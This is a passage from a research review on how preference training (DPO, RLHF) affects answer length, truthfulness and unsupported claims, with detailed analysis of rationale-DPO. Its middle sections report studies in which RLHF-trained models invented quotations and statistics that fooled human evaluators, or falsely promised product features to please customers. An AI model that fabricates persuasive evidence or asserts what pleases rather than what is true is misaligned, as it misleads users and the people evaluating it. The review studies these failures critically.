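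The studies' results also differ on whether DPO makes this model more verbose. Average length rose by 21% in one study and stayed flat or fell slightly in the others. The preference pairs may explain some of this difference. Lu and colleagues and Liu, Bai and colleagues used the answers stored in UltraFeedback, which came from other models. Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five new answers to each prompt, then used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst. With those pairs, ordinary DPO raised the win rate by 14 points without lengthening the answers. The judges and other settings differed too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

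### Length and truthfulness

Singhal et al. and Park et al. relied on rewards and win rates. Liu, Bai et al. also tested knowledge and reasoning, but not truthfulness. The other three studies used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

TruthfulQA scores often rose along with answer length. When Lu and colleagues trained Tulu 2 with DPO, average length on AlpacaEval rose by 42%, and the TruthfulQA score rose from 33.8 to 39.7. Length-regularised DPO eliminated the growth in length and had the same TruthfulQA score as DPO. SamPO scored slightly higher, at 41.4. Meng and colleagues were surprised that every preference-training method they tried improved TruthfulQA scores, some by more than ten points. They suspect that UltraFeedback contains pairs that emphasise truthfulness, which is plausible because GPT-4 rated truthfulness separately when labelling the dataset.

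In Chen and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the quality score got about 34.6% on TruthfulQA, compared with 33.7% to 33.9% for policies trained with an ordinary reward model whose responses were the same length, a difference of six to eight questions. Chen and colleagues used the multiple-choice form of the test, in which a model only has to pick the true answer from a list, so a policy could improve on it and still add false details when writing several paragraphs.

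Lu and colleagues came closest to checking written answers for errors. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 480,000 preference pairs and had 30 annotators mark its answers as incorrect or acceptable. In reading comprehension, annotators accepted 81.3% of answers before preference training, 85.3% after DPO and 87.5% after SamPO. The corresponding figures for logical reasoning were 69.5%, 73.3% and 83.6%. Lu and colleagues don't report how long these answers were, so it is unclear whether shorter answers contributed to SamPO's advantage.

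## Training experiments on unsupported claims, and whether length is the cause

Ordinary preference training can increase the number of unsupported claims in a model's answers, and longer answers seem to account for much of the increase. But training can also lead a model to assert things it has no basis for without increasing the total number of claims it makes, and some training makes answers longer while reducing errors.

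Training can have three separate effects on a model's claims. The model can make more claims that are as reliable as before, add claims that are less reliable than its earlier ones, or state a doubtful claim more confidently. Asked about a minor actor, for instance, it might list ten films instead of five just as accurately, fill out the list with guesses, or, without making the answer longer, drop "probably" from a guess it would have made anyway.

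### Errors before and after DPO

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) counted the claims in answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after DPO in *FLAME*. They first fine-tuned the model on human answers to 3,200 prompts. The model then wrote several answers to each prompt in a larger set and scored its own answers for how well they followed the instruction. These scores determined the chosen and rejected answers for DPO. The table gives averages per answer for biographies, AlpacaEval prompts that call for facts, and FAVA, a mixed set of knowledge questions.

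| Prompts | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision | Change in length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% | +22% |
| AlpacaEval, factual | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% | +64% |
| FAVA | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% | +69% |

Unsupported claims rose on all three sets, but so did supported ones, and precision changed little. For biographies, the total number of claims rose from 47.9 to 59.6. With the same share unsupported as before, the longer biographies would have contained 33.3 unsupported claims. The larger number of claims therefore accounts for about 6.5 of the 8.2 additional unsupported claims, and the rise in the unsupported share accounts for the other 1.7.

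On the other two sets, errors grew by a smaller percentage than claims did, so the claims became slightly more reliable overall. FAVA's precision still fell because it is averaged over answers, so an answer with few claims counts as much as one with many.

Lin and colleagues attribute unsupported claims to a reward that gives higher scores to long, detailed answers. Their results fit that explanation, but DPO changed the content of the answers as well as their length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The preference labels also came from the model itself, and human raters might have produced different ones.

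Supervised fine-tuning had already added more unsupported claims than preference training did. The pretrained model, shown five example biographies, made 13.5 unsupported claims per biography with 53.1% precision. Fine-tuning on human answers nearly doubled the unsupported claims to 26.8. Anyone comparing a finished chat model only with its pretrained version would wrongly attribute this increase to preference training.

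### More convincing, but no more accurate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could still recognise a model's wrong answers after it was trained with RLHF. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the story. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

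The researchers trained the reading model with PPO against two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming reward checked only whether a program passed two simple tests. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
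| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judged arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so the higher approval came mostly from more convincing errors. The model invented evidence before and after training, but the evidence it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one answer about open-access publishing, the trained model made up quotations with precise economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Invented evidence like this is persuasive, but it also adds unsupported claims, and the experiment didn't hold the arguments' length constant. The experiment therefore separates persuasiveness from accuracy, but it doesn't separate the effect of confident wording from the effect of added claims.

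Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that paper's code. The reward models for the reading task were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The training code also cut the stories so short that GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluation is also limited in practice.

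When Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model and the policy the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason step by step, training with the Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. The original result is still evidence about training with a reward that can't distinguish true answers from false ones, but it probably overstates what happens when both models have the information they need.

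### Claims that no longer follow the evidence

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what information the model had. They simulated a shop where an assistant has product data that the customer can't see. The customer asks for a feature, and the data show that the cheapest product has it, show that the product doesn't, or are inconclusive. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

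| What the product data indicated | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

This is the clearest evidence that training can cause unsupported claims even when length is not the cause. Each test concerns one claim about one feature, so the change can't come from the model making more claims. The model also often promised a feature that the data in its prompt ruled out, and missing knowledge can't explain that.

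To check whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products. They took the probability it gave to an answer as its belief p, and set y to 1 if it told the customer the claim was true and 0 if it told them it was false. Their "Bullshit Index" is:

BI = 1 − | correlation(p, y) |

Suppose a model gives four claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely ones and denies the others, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the claims at 0.9 and 0.1 and denies the other two, the correlation is zero and the index is 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still largely represented the truth but had become less committed to reporting it. Their conclusion assumes that multiple-choice probabilities fairly measure what the model represents.

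The reward also favoured false promises unusually strongly, because customers rated the assistant on immediate satisfaction. Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shop, but by only 9.4% in a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios and 4.2% on political prompts. A model judge counted these claims, and human annotators agreed poorly on what should count. Ordinary reward models may still encourage unverified claims, since the ones Fein and colleagues tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones.

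### Why one study found fewer errors after RLHF

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dawn After the Dark* that RLHF reduced errors. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca and Vicuna, with PPO and tested them on 1,000 questions from five domains. The table gives the share of answers with at least one false claim, followed by the average share of an answer's claims that were false.

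| Domain | Alpaca, answers with an error | Alpaca, false claims | Vicuna, answers with an error | Vicuna, false claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedicine | 75.6% → 67.0% | 30.9% → 28.3% | 72.6% → 70.9% | 27.8% → 25.9% |
| Finance | 73.4% → 70.1% | 29.0% → 28.7% | 73.1% → 70.3% | 25.3% → 23.9% |
| Science | 48.0% → 47.0% | 13.2% → 13.8% | 49.5% → 48.5% | 13.8% → 13.5% |
| Education | 78.8% → 64.0% | 28.9% → 26.3% | 70.8% → 68.3% | 27.6% → 25.4% |
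| Open domain | 65.3% → 55.3% | 29.0% → 25.0% | 64.5% → 53.8% | 30.3% → 25.8% |

The labels are probably the main reason for the difference. GPT-4 listed the false statements in a model's answer and rewrote it, up to five times, until it found none. The rewrite became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one, so these pairs rewarded accuracy directly. The pairs in *FLAME* rewarded following instructions, and the simulated shop rewarded customer satisfaction. When Wen and colleagues replaced the flawed rewards in their own study with one that was always correct, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

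The results also depend on the domain. Li and colleagues saw clear gains on open-domain questions and almost none on science questions. Their training questions came from the same benchmark as their test questions, which should favour the trained models. Similarly, the harm in the simulated shop was largest on the kind of task the model had trained on.

Differences in measurement make the contrast look larger. Li and colleagues counted only claims that GPT-4 labeled false and left out those it couldn't label true or false, whereas *FLAME* counted every unsupported claim. GPT-4 also corrected the training answers and graded the test answers, so the policies may partly have learned to avoid what GPT-4 marks as wrong. The error rate can also fall while the number of errors rises, as happened with the factual AlpacaEval prompts in *FLAME*.

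Li and colleagues report that answers became more concise after RLHF, but give no lengths. For Alpaca in education, the share of answers with an error fell by about a fifth, while the share of claims that were false fell by only about a tenth. This is consistent with answers containing fewer claims, so brevity may explain some of the improvement.

### Three explanations for errors in longer answers

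A direct test of length has to vary the length of answers while keeping the model the same. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* does this by asking GPT-4o for answers of between 100 and 500 words. Precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% for biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% for descriptions of things such as viruses.

Longer biographies contain more errors because they make more claims and because those claims are less reliable. If a 100-word biography contains 20 claims and a 500-word one contains 100, the average number of unsupported claims rises from 1.1 to 9.5. If precision had stayed the same, it would have risen to only 5.5, so slightly more than half of the increase comes from the number of claims and the rest from lower reliability.

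One experiment found little evidence that early errors cause later ones, a possible explanation for the lower reliability. The researchers changed a correct first sentence into a false one, for example by altering a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue. Precision in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, while precision over everything after the first sentence rose from 90.8% to 91.2%. Errors in neighbouring claims were correlated, but only at about 0.1, and the correlation disappeared at greater distances.

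Another explanation is that models become less accurate when they have more preceding text to keep track of. To test this, the researchers asked for a section of varying length on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. Precision in the career section was 92.5% after about 100 words of early life and 92.3% after about 400.

The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a single topic, such as early life. In the other, it wrote 200 words on each of two topics. The researchers combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%. Answers were the same length in both conditions, so the lower precision came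 from writing more about each topic.

These experiments are good evidence that asking GPT-4o for more detail makes it less accurate, and that a shortage of reliable knowledge is a large part of the reason. But they involve only one model and no preference training. Preference training doesn't specify where a model should add text, so the model could add facts it can state accurately. In *FLAME*, the biographies after DPO had 11.7 more claims on average but only 3.5 more supported ones. About 30% of the net increase was supported, compared with 44% of claims before DPO, as expected if the model had run short of facts. On the factual AlpacaEval prompts, however, 53% of the net increase was supported, a higher share than before DPO.

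### Writing more when unsure

Uncertainty can also make a model's responses longer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions with answers of at most three words and told them to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. They counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose responses to 29% of questions on average across five datasets.

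Some of these responses avoided the question. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, one model wrote "It is very large". Others listed several possible answers. For a story in which teenagers had to dress as bunnies, one model named pig, donkey and rabbit costumes.

Verbose responses were less accurate in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 12 points. Accuracy was the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response. This measure favours longer responses, so the true gap may be larger. Model uncertainty, measured by token probabilities or by disagreement between repeated answers, also tended to be higher for longer responses.

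Zhang, Das and Zhang suggest that when no next token is clearly the most likely, a model may start with something safe, such as repeating part of the question. These opening words rarely complete a sentence, so the model has to keep writing.

The evidence is only a correlation. Hard questions could make responses both longer and less accurate, in which case cutting the extra words wouldn't make the answers right. The researchers' remedy, which passes a question to a stronger model whenever the first response is verbose, doesn't test this because it changes the model as well as the length. It is also uncertain how far results about four-word answers apply to essays. But the results show why a correlation between length and errors in a trained model wouldn't prove that length caused the errors.

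### Longer answers with fewer errors

Training can lengthen answers while reducing unsupported claims, so length itself does not seem to be the problem. In *FLAME*, Lin and colleagues trained one model with DPO on pairs that differed in factual precision, as judged by a checker that looked claims up in retrieved documents. On the factual AlpacaEval prompts, answers became 23% longer than before DPO, and unsupported claims fell from 29.0 to 19.0. On FAVA, answers became 21% longer and unsupported claims fell from 25.8 to 15.9.

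The total number of claims fell by about a fifth on both sets, even though there was more text. Word count can therefore be a poor guide to the number of checkable claims. But general quality was lower than with ordinary DPO. In a comparison of the two models, a GPT-4 judge preferred this model's answers only 40.8% of the time.

The full *FLAME* method is designed to avoid that drawback. It separates prompts that need factual answers from those that don't. In supervised fine-tuning, the factual prompts are paired with answers that the pretrained model wrote itself, while the others keep their human answers. The DPO stage then combines ordinary preference pairs with the factuality pairs. Compared with the standard process, unsupported claims per biography fell from 35.0 to 28.5, and supported ones rose slightly, from 24.6 to 25.9. The judge preferred the new model's answers 51.2% of the time,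 so general quality didn't suffer.

Other training with factuality labels has also reduced errors, including in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), but the effect on length depends on what else the reward includes. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded accuracy, relevance and detail, which led to 88% more factual claims and precision 22 points above the base model's. Some of the added facts had little to do with the question, and a judge preferred the new answers only 45.7% of the time. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers it examined. By contrast, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that answers grew longer when a reward for the number of claims was added, and that this design had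 the lowest accuracy of those it compared.

Making the chosen answers more truthful doesn't always reduce unsupported claims. In a pilot study with a 7-billion-parameter model, Lin and colleagues used biographies written using retrieved documents as the chosen answers and the model's own biographies as the rejected ones. The retrieved versions were much more accurate, but after DPO on these pairs the model's unsupported claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography, and its precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. When both answers in each pair came from the model itself and the more accurate one was chosen, unsupported claims fell slightly, from 21.8 to 20.7.

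Lin and colleagues think the retrieved biographies taught the model to state kinds of facts it didn't know. This may also help explain why GPT-4's corrections didn't cause the same harm in *The Dawn After the Dark*, where the corrected answers trained only the reward model and the policy learned from answers it had written itself.

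## Training experiments that add rationales to preference pairs

Researchers can keep the preference pairs and verdicts as they are and add a written reason for each verdict. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, trained models this way and reported better answers from fewer pairs, with less verbosity and less hallucination. The evidence for better answers is fairly good. Answers were much shorter in the main experiments but not on AlpacaEval, and the evidence for less hallucination is a gain of one or two points on short trivia questions.

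### Reasons written after the verdict

Just and colleagues took 12,000 preference pairs for training and 512 for testing from each of two public datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback. Neither dataset included rationales for why one answer in a pair was preferred, so they had a language model write them. In most experiments this was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which was also the model they trained. They used one prompt to get general rationales, which give the reason at a high level, and another to get detailed ones, which point to specifics in the question and the answers.

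One pair was about the organs that secrete hormones to keep the body in balance. In the general rationale, Mistral wrote that the chosen answer directly identified the kidneys, while the rejected one "goes into excessive detail". In the detailed rationale, it said that the chosen answer named hormones such as erythropoietin and renin and explained what they do, while the rejected one mentioned only that the kidneys secrete hormones. The rejected answer can hardly have had both too much detail and too little, so at least one rationale misdescribes the pair.

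Such a rationale also can't recover the rater's own reason. In the Curie example, the rater was in a hurry and picked the longer answer. A model asked to explain this choice would probably write that the longer answer covers Curie's career more fully, and it might list the invented patent as a strength. The rationale adds the model's own knowledge and preferences to the data, which may be useful.

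### An extra term in the loss

Rationale-DPO comes from a simple step in probability. The chance of seeing both a verdict and a rationale is the chance of the verdict multiplied by the chance of the rationale given the verdict. DPO already has a formula for the first factor, and the policy can supply the second, since it is a language model and gives a probability to any text. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

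L = − average of [ log σ(Δ) + γ log π_θ( rationale | x, y_c preferred to y_r ) ]

Δ is the difference in implicit rewards from ordinary DPO. To compute the new term, the researchers show the policy the prompt and both answers, ask it to explain why the chosen answer is better, and measure the probability it assigns to the stored rationale. γ sets the weight of this term. The derivation implies a value of 1, but the researchers used 2 in the main experiments.

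The rationale term can easily dominate the DPO term. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the DPO term at the start of training pushes up the log-probability of each token in the chosen answer with a weight of 0.05. The formula as written sums over the rationale's tokens and gives each one a weight of 2, 40 times larger. A policy trained this way would spend much of its training learning to write explanations. If the code averages over the tokens instead, each token in a 60-token rationale gets a weight of about 0.03, and the two terms are roughly in balance.

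After training, users give the policy prompts to answer and never ask it for rationales. Learning to write rationales can affect its answers only because both tasks use the same weights. It's plausible that a model trained to explain why a direct answer is better will also write more direct answers, but the derivation doesn't show this.

### What the theory covers

Just and colleagues support the method with a bound from information theory. It limits the generalisation error, the gap between a model's average loss on its training pairs and on new pairs:

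- with rationales: error ≤ √( (2s²/n) · ( I(θ; Z) + δ + η ) )
- without rationales: error ≤ √( (2s²/n) · ( I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z) ) )

Here n is the number of pairs, s describes how widely the loss varies, and θ is the trained weights. S is the prompt with its two answers, and Z is the verdict. I(θ; Z) is the mutual information between weights and verdicts, or how much knowing one tells you about the other. I(θ; S | Z) is the information the weights contain about the prompt and answers beyond the verdicts, including accidental patterns that won't recur in new data. The constant δ caps this information when the rationale is also known, and η caps the information the rationale adds to the verdict.

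Suppose I(θ; Z) is 1, I(θ; S | Z) is 8, and δ and η add up to 2. The sums in brackets are then 3 with rationales and 9 without, so a model trained with rationales needs a third as many pairs to reach the same bound.

The theorem concerns a model that receives the rationale as input and predicts which answer won, whereas Rationale-DPO gives the policy the verdict and trains it to produce the rationale. A good bound for the first task doesn't establish anything definite about the second, and neither task involves the length or truth of the answers that a policy writes. Comparing two upper bounds also doesn't show which actual error is smaller.

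The condition on η is also hard to meet. A verdict is a single bit recording which answer won, and real rationales contain far more than that. Nobody could guess a sentence about kidneys and renin, for example, from knowing that the first answer won. The bound favours rationales that do little more than restate the verdict, which have the least to teach. Even so, Just and colleagues use the condition on η to explain their finding that general rationales work faster than detailed ones. They describe their justification for the condition on δ as partial.

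A companion theorem measures how much a rationale adds to what the two answers already reveal about the verdict. It treats the rationale as a binary signal of which answer won. If the answers alone suggest a 70% chance that the first one won, the remaining uncertainty is 0.88 bits, and a rationale that correctly identifies the winner 90% of the time removes 0.46 of those bits. Just and colleagues conclude that rationales help most where the answers alone would make a model overconfident. In their experiments, however, the model wrote each rationale to justify a verdict it already had, so the signal only repeats the label, which ordinary DPO also has.

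### Higher win rates from fewer pairs

The experiments support adding rationales more strongly than the theory does. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers for one pass. After preference training, GPT-4o compared the models' answers to the test prompts, repeating each comparison three times with the order shuffled. On Orca, ordinary DPO's win rate against the fine-tuned model levelled off at about 60% with 9,000 pairs. Rationale-DPO reached 60% with 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%.

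In direct comparisons, rationale-DPO won more than 60% of the time on both datasets. With only 1,000 training pairs, its answers still beat those of DPO models trained on 11,000 or 12,000. Rationales increase the computing time needed to train on each pair, but human labels usually cost more than computing time.

Mistral's own rationales worked, as did those from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-Mini, a model with about 3 billion parameters, so the advantage does not come from copying a stronger model. Just and colleagues also added rationales to odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which does not use a frozen reference model. The version with rationales won 55% of comparisons, and the original won 43%.

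The size of the advantage is unclear. As γ varied from 1 to 10 on Orca, the win rate against DPO stayed between 60% and 66% for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and between 55% and 62% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For a third model, Zephyr-7B-Beta, general rationales won 55% to 58% of comparisons, but detailed ones only tied with DPO. The paper does not explain why a separate test of longer training gave win rates of 76% and 74% after a single pass, well above the 57% that the instruction-tuned Mistral scored at the default γ.

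All these win rates are harder to interpret because the prompt asked GPT-4o which answer was "more helpful, harmless, and concise". This wording gives an advantage to a model whose answers are a fraction of the other's length. It could help offset verbosity bias, but GPT-4o may not need that correction, since *Judging the Judges* found that it had no clear preference for padded text under a plain prompt. The wording also affects the claim about data efficiency. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate fell as the number of pairs grew, which Just and colleagues attribute to overfitting and longer answers. A judge told to favour concise answers would mark such a model down even if the extra text were useful.

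### Shuffled and reversed rationales

To test whether the content of the rationales matters, the researchers shuffled the detailed rationales so that each preference pair had one written for a different pair, and rewrote the general rationales to mean the opposite. In comparisons with a model trained on the original rationales, the model trained on shuffled ones won less than 1% of the time and the model trained on reversed ones won 10%.

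These results rule out the idea that any additional text would produce the same gain. They don't measure how much good rationales help, because spoiled rationales did worse than none. An ordinary DPO model won more than a third of its comparisons with rationale-DPO in most of these tests, whereas the model trained with shuffled rationales won almost none. Training a model to produce irrelevant text seems to have damaged it badly.

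The size of the damage also shows how much the rationale term influences the policy, so errors in the rationales are a concern. The kidney example suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model makes such errors. Just and colleagues did not report how many of their rationales were accurate.

### Much shorter answers, on some prompts

The table gives the average length of the answers in each dataset, the average length of the trained models' answers to its test prompts, and the models' exact-match scores on TriviaQA. The dataset lengths are in characters, and the models' lengths presumably are too.

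| | Orca | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of chosen answers | 784 | 1,305 |
| Length of rejected answers | 978 | 1,124 |
| Length after DPO | 2,021 | 2,066 |
| Length after rationale-DPO | 364 | 1,299 |
| TriviaQA after DPO | 34.9% | 31.5% |
| TriviaQA after rationale-DPO | 35.7% | 33.1% |

The UltraFeedback result is the best evidence that rationales restrain length. Chosen answers in that dataset are longer than rejected ones, so training on the pairs encourages longer answers. DPO without rationales produced answers well over 50% longer than the chosen ones. With rationales, answers were on average almost exactly as long as the chosen ones.

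The Orca result is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Orca's chosen answers are shorter than the rejected ones, so the pairs should teach brevity, yet the DPO model's answers were more than two and a half times as long as the chosen ones. One of the printed examples suggests that the model had trouble stopping. Asked where a narrator who plans a semester in Finland will be in a few months, it answered correctly in its first sentence, went on to give advice about long-distance relationships, and was still writing when the excerpt ended. Rationale-DPO answered the same question in two sentences, but any alternative would look concise next to a baseline that doesn't stop when it should.

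However, rationale-DPO's answers averaged 364 characters, less than half the length of Orca's chosen answers. Some of the chosen answers may have been wordier than necessary, but a gap that large could also mean that the policy left out information the reader needed. A judge asked to favour concise answers is poorly suited to detect such omissions.

On AlpacaEval, the difference in length all but disappeared. Just and colleagues trained two models on the Orca pairs and reported these average lengths in characters:

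| Model | Before training | DPO | Rationale-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1,676 | 1,632 | 1,627 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,899 | 1,759 | 1,750 |

The second row must be Llama's, since Meng and colleagues also measured 1,899 characters for that model before training. DPO alone produced about nine tenths of the reduction in answer length. Adding rationales shortened Mistral's answers by another five characters and Llama's by another nine.

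Rationale-DPO had higher raw and length-controlled win rates than DPO for both models. The two methods' answers were practically equal in length, so brevity can't explain the gain. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that rationales improve general quality.

The reason length fell on only one set of prompts is uncertain. Many Orca prompts call for a fact or a line of structured data, while AlpacaEval's are more open-ended. Rationale-DPO may have taught the policy to fit the length of its answers to the request, which would be better than a uniform cut. In the paper's examples, it wrote one tweet when the prompt asked for one, where the DPO model wrote several, but it wrote at length when the prompt asked for an article. This explanation doesn't account for why the DPO model wrote more on Orca's simple prompts than on AlpacaEval's, which again suggests that the Orca baseline was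 faulty.

### Did the rationales ask for brevity?

Just and colleagues offer their own explanation, observing that answers get much shorter when the rationales mention conciseness. All three general rationales they print for Orca do so in some form: the rejected answer adds an explanation nobody asked for, includes unnecessary details, or goes into too much detail. These rationales, which Mistral wrote, fit the data, since Orca's rejected answers are longer on average.

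If this explanation is right, rationales do not inherently reduce verbosity. The policy learns from the reasons they give, so whether they shorten or lengthen answers depends on those reasons. Rationales that praise thoroughness might lengthen answers, and a model could often praise it when writing rationales for a dataset where longer answers usually win. The UltraFeedback result is some evidence against this worry, but the paper includes no UltraFeedback rationales, so it is unclear which qualities they praised.

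The policy may also have become brief because it was trained to write short rationales. The three general rationales have 46, 59 and 69 words, and its Orca answers, at 364 characters or roughly 60 words, were about as long. This can't fully explain the brevity, since the UltraFeedback answers averaged 1,299 characters after the same kind of training.

The experiment with shuffled and reversed rationales could have helped separate the two explanations, but the researchers report only win rates for these models, not answer lengths. Shuffled rationales are as short as the originals and contain the same remarks about conciseness, attached to the wrong pairs. Reversed rationales would tend to praise detail, so if answers had stayed short after training on them, practice with short texts would be the likelier cause. A direct test would use two sets of rationales of equal length for the same pairs,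 one of which never mentions length or detail.

They also did not compare rationale-DPO with any algorithm designed to correct for length. The paper mentions length-regularised DPO only when discussing earlier work, partly to warn readers about its similar abbreviation. The results therefore can't show whether richer data restrain length better than a changed loss does. Length-regularised DPO needs no rationales and adds almost no computation, so a rationale method that matched it on length would still have to produce better answers to be worth the extra work.

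### Trivia scores and invented cricketers

The claim about hallucination is based on TriviaQA, where rationale-DPO scored 0.8 points higher than DPO after training on Orca and 1.6 points higher after training on UltraFeedback. The paper gives no error range for these scores. It also gives no score for the models before preference training, so DPO may have harmed recall and rationales limited the harm, or DPO may have done no harm and rationales improved recall slightly.

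Strict exact-match scoring also penalises extra words, and DPO's answers were wordy, at least on the preference datasets' own prompts. Some or all of the gap could be a difference in style. TriviaQA scores do not measure the accuracy of the other claims in a long answer, and Just and colleagues call for future work to measure hallucinations in the models' answers.

One of their examples shows why this is needed. Both models had to write an article based on a single sentence, which reported that Jack Tector and Nathan Smith had received their first call-ups to the Irish cricket team. The DPO model wrote that Tector was 23 and Smith 21, and the rationale-DPO model reversed the ages. The rationale-DPO model also wrote that Tector came from Wiltshire, had made a first-class debut for a Northamptonshire side in 2019 and bowled left-arm spin, and that Smith was an opening batsman from County Antrim.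 None of this was in the prompt. One example is little evidence of how often either model invents details, but here training with rationales did not prevent it.

The researchers could easily have counted the claims in the answers they already had. Rationale-DPO may well have reduced the number of errors on Orca just by making the answers less than a fifth as long. An improvement in precision would be more interesting, because it would mean that a larger share of the policy's claims were correct.

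### The revised paper and later methods

The revised abstract of *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* no longer includes the claim that rationales reduce verbosity bias and hallucination. It keeps the claims of faster learning and higher final performance, which the experiments support better. This isn't a retraction, since researchers cut claims from abstracts for many reasons, but readers who know the paper from its first abstract may think it claims more than the revised abstract does.

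No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The nearest later work changes the method, the models or the meaning of "rationale". *Critique Before Thinking* (2025), for example, aims to reduce hallucination in models that answer questions about images. A language model uses each question's reference answer to write background reasoning, such as how a reflective surface can alter an object's apparent colour. This reasoning is added to the question, and a round of DPO follows. These rationales explain an answer rather than a preference, so the results don't directly test the claims for rationale-DPO.

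*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) takes a more closely related approach and includes the comparison with length corrections that the earlier study lacks. Its method uses a language model to extract explicit features of what raters preferred in each pair, assigns such features to new prompts, and uses them to generate pairs for further rounds of DPO. The researchers also tried length-regularised DPO, which cut the average answer length only from 1,709 to 1,613, about 6%. Applying a length penalty when labelling the pairs reduced length little and made performance worse. They conclude that such corrections are often unstable. Park and colleagues had brought length back almost to the starting model's level with the same regulariser, so its effectiveness seems to depend on the set-up.

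Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, reverse the direction of rationale-DPO. Instead of training the policy to write a comment about given answers, they train it to write an answer that fits a given comment. The starting model answers a prompt, and a person or another model comments, perhaps that the answer is redundant but correct. The comment then goes in front of the prompt, and the policy learns to reproduce the answer that earned it. After training, a user supplies the comment they would like the answer to deserve. The ideal result is:

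π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(c | x, y)

The last factor is the chance that answer y would receive comment c. Suppose the starting model writes a padded answer 80% of the time and a brief one 20% of the time. A reviewer would call the padded answer "accurate and concise" in 5% of cases and the brief one in 60%. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.04 for the padded answer and 0.12 for the brief one, so a policy given that comment writes the brief answer 75% of the time (0.12 / 0.16).

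Luo and colleagues' approach addresses two weaknesses of rationale-DPO. The policy receives the written comment as an input when it is in use, so the comment's effect on the answer doesn't depend on indirect learning through shared weights. The approach also doesn't need preference pairs. Just and colleagues had suggested extending their own method to single answers, for which UltraFeedback already contains written explanations. In a further stage of Luo and colleagues' method, the policy generates answers conditioned on favourable comments, receives new comments on those answers, and trains again. In pilot experiments, they found that the method matched or beat GRPO and an offline method that learns from selected answers. This is evidence that comments can replace numerical scores without a loss of performance, but the results don't establish that asking for an accurate answer reduces unsupported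 claims.

The formula suggests a limit, because the factor p(c | x, y) describes what a reviewer would write, whether or not it is true. A reviewer who misses most errors, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment did, will call many false answers accurate. Asking the policy for "accurate" answers will then produce answers that look accurate to that reviewer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with feedback in words, also warns that models that learn from full critiques may come to follow them even when the critiques are wrong.

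## Rationales used to train reward models

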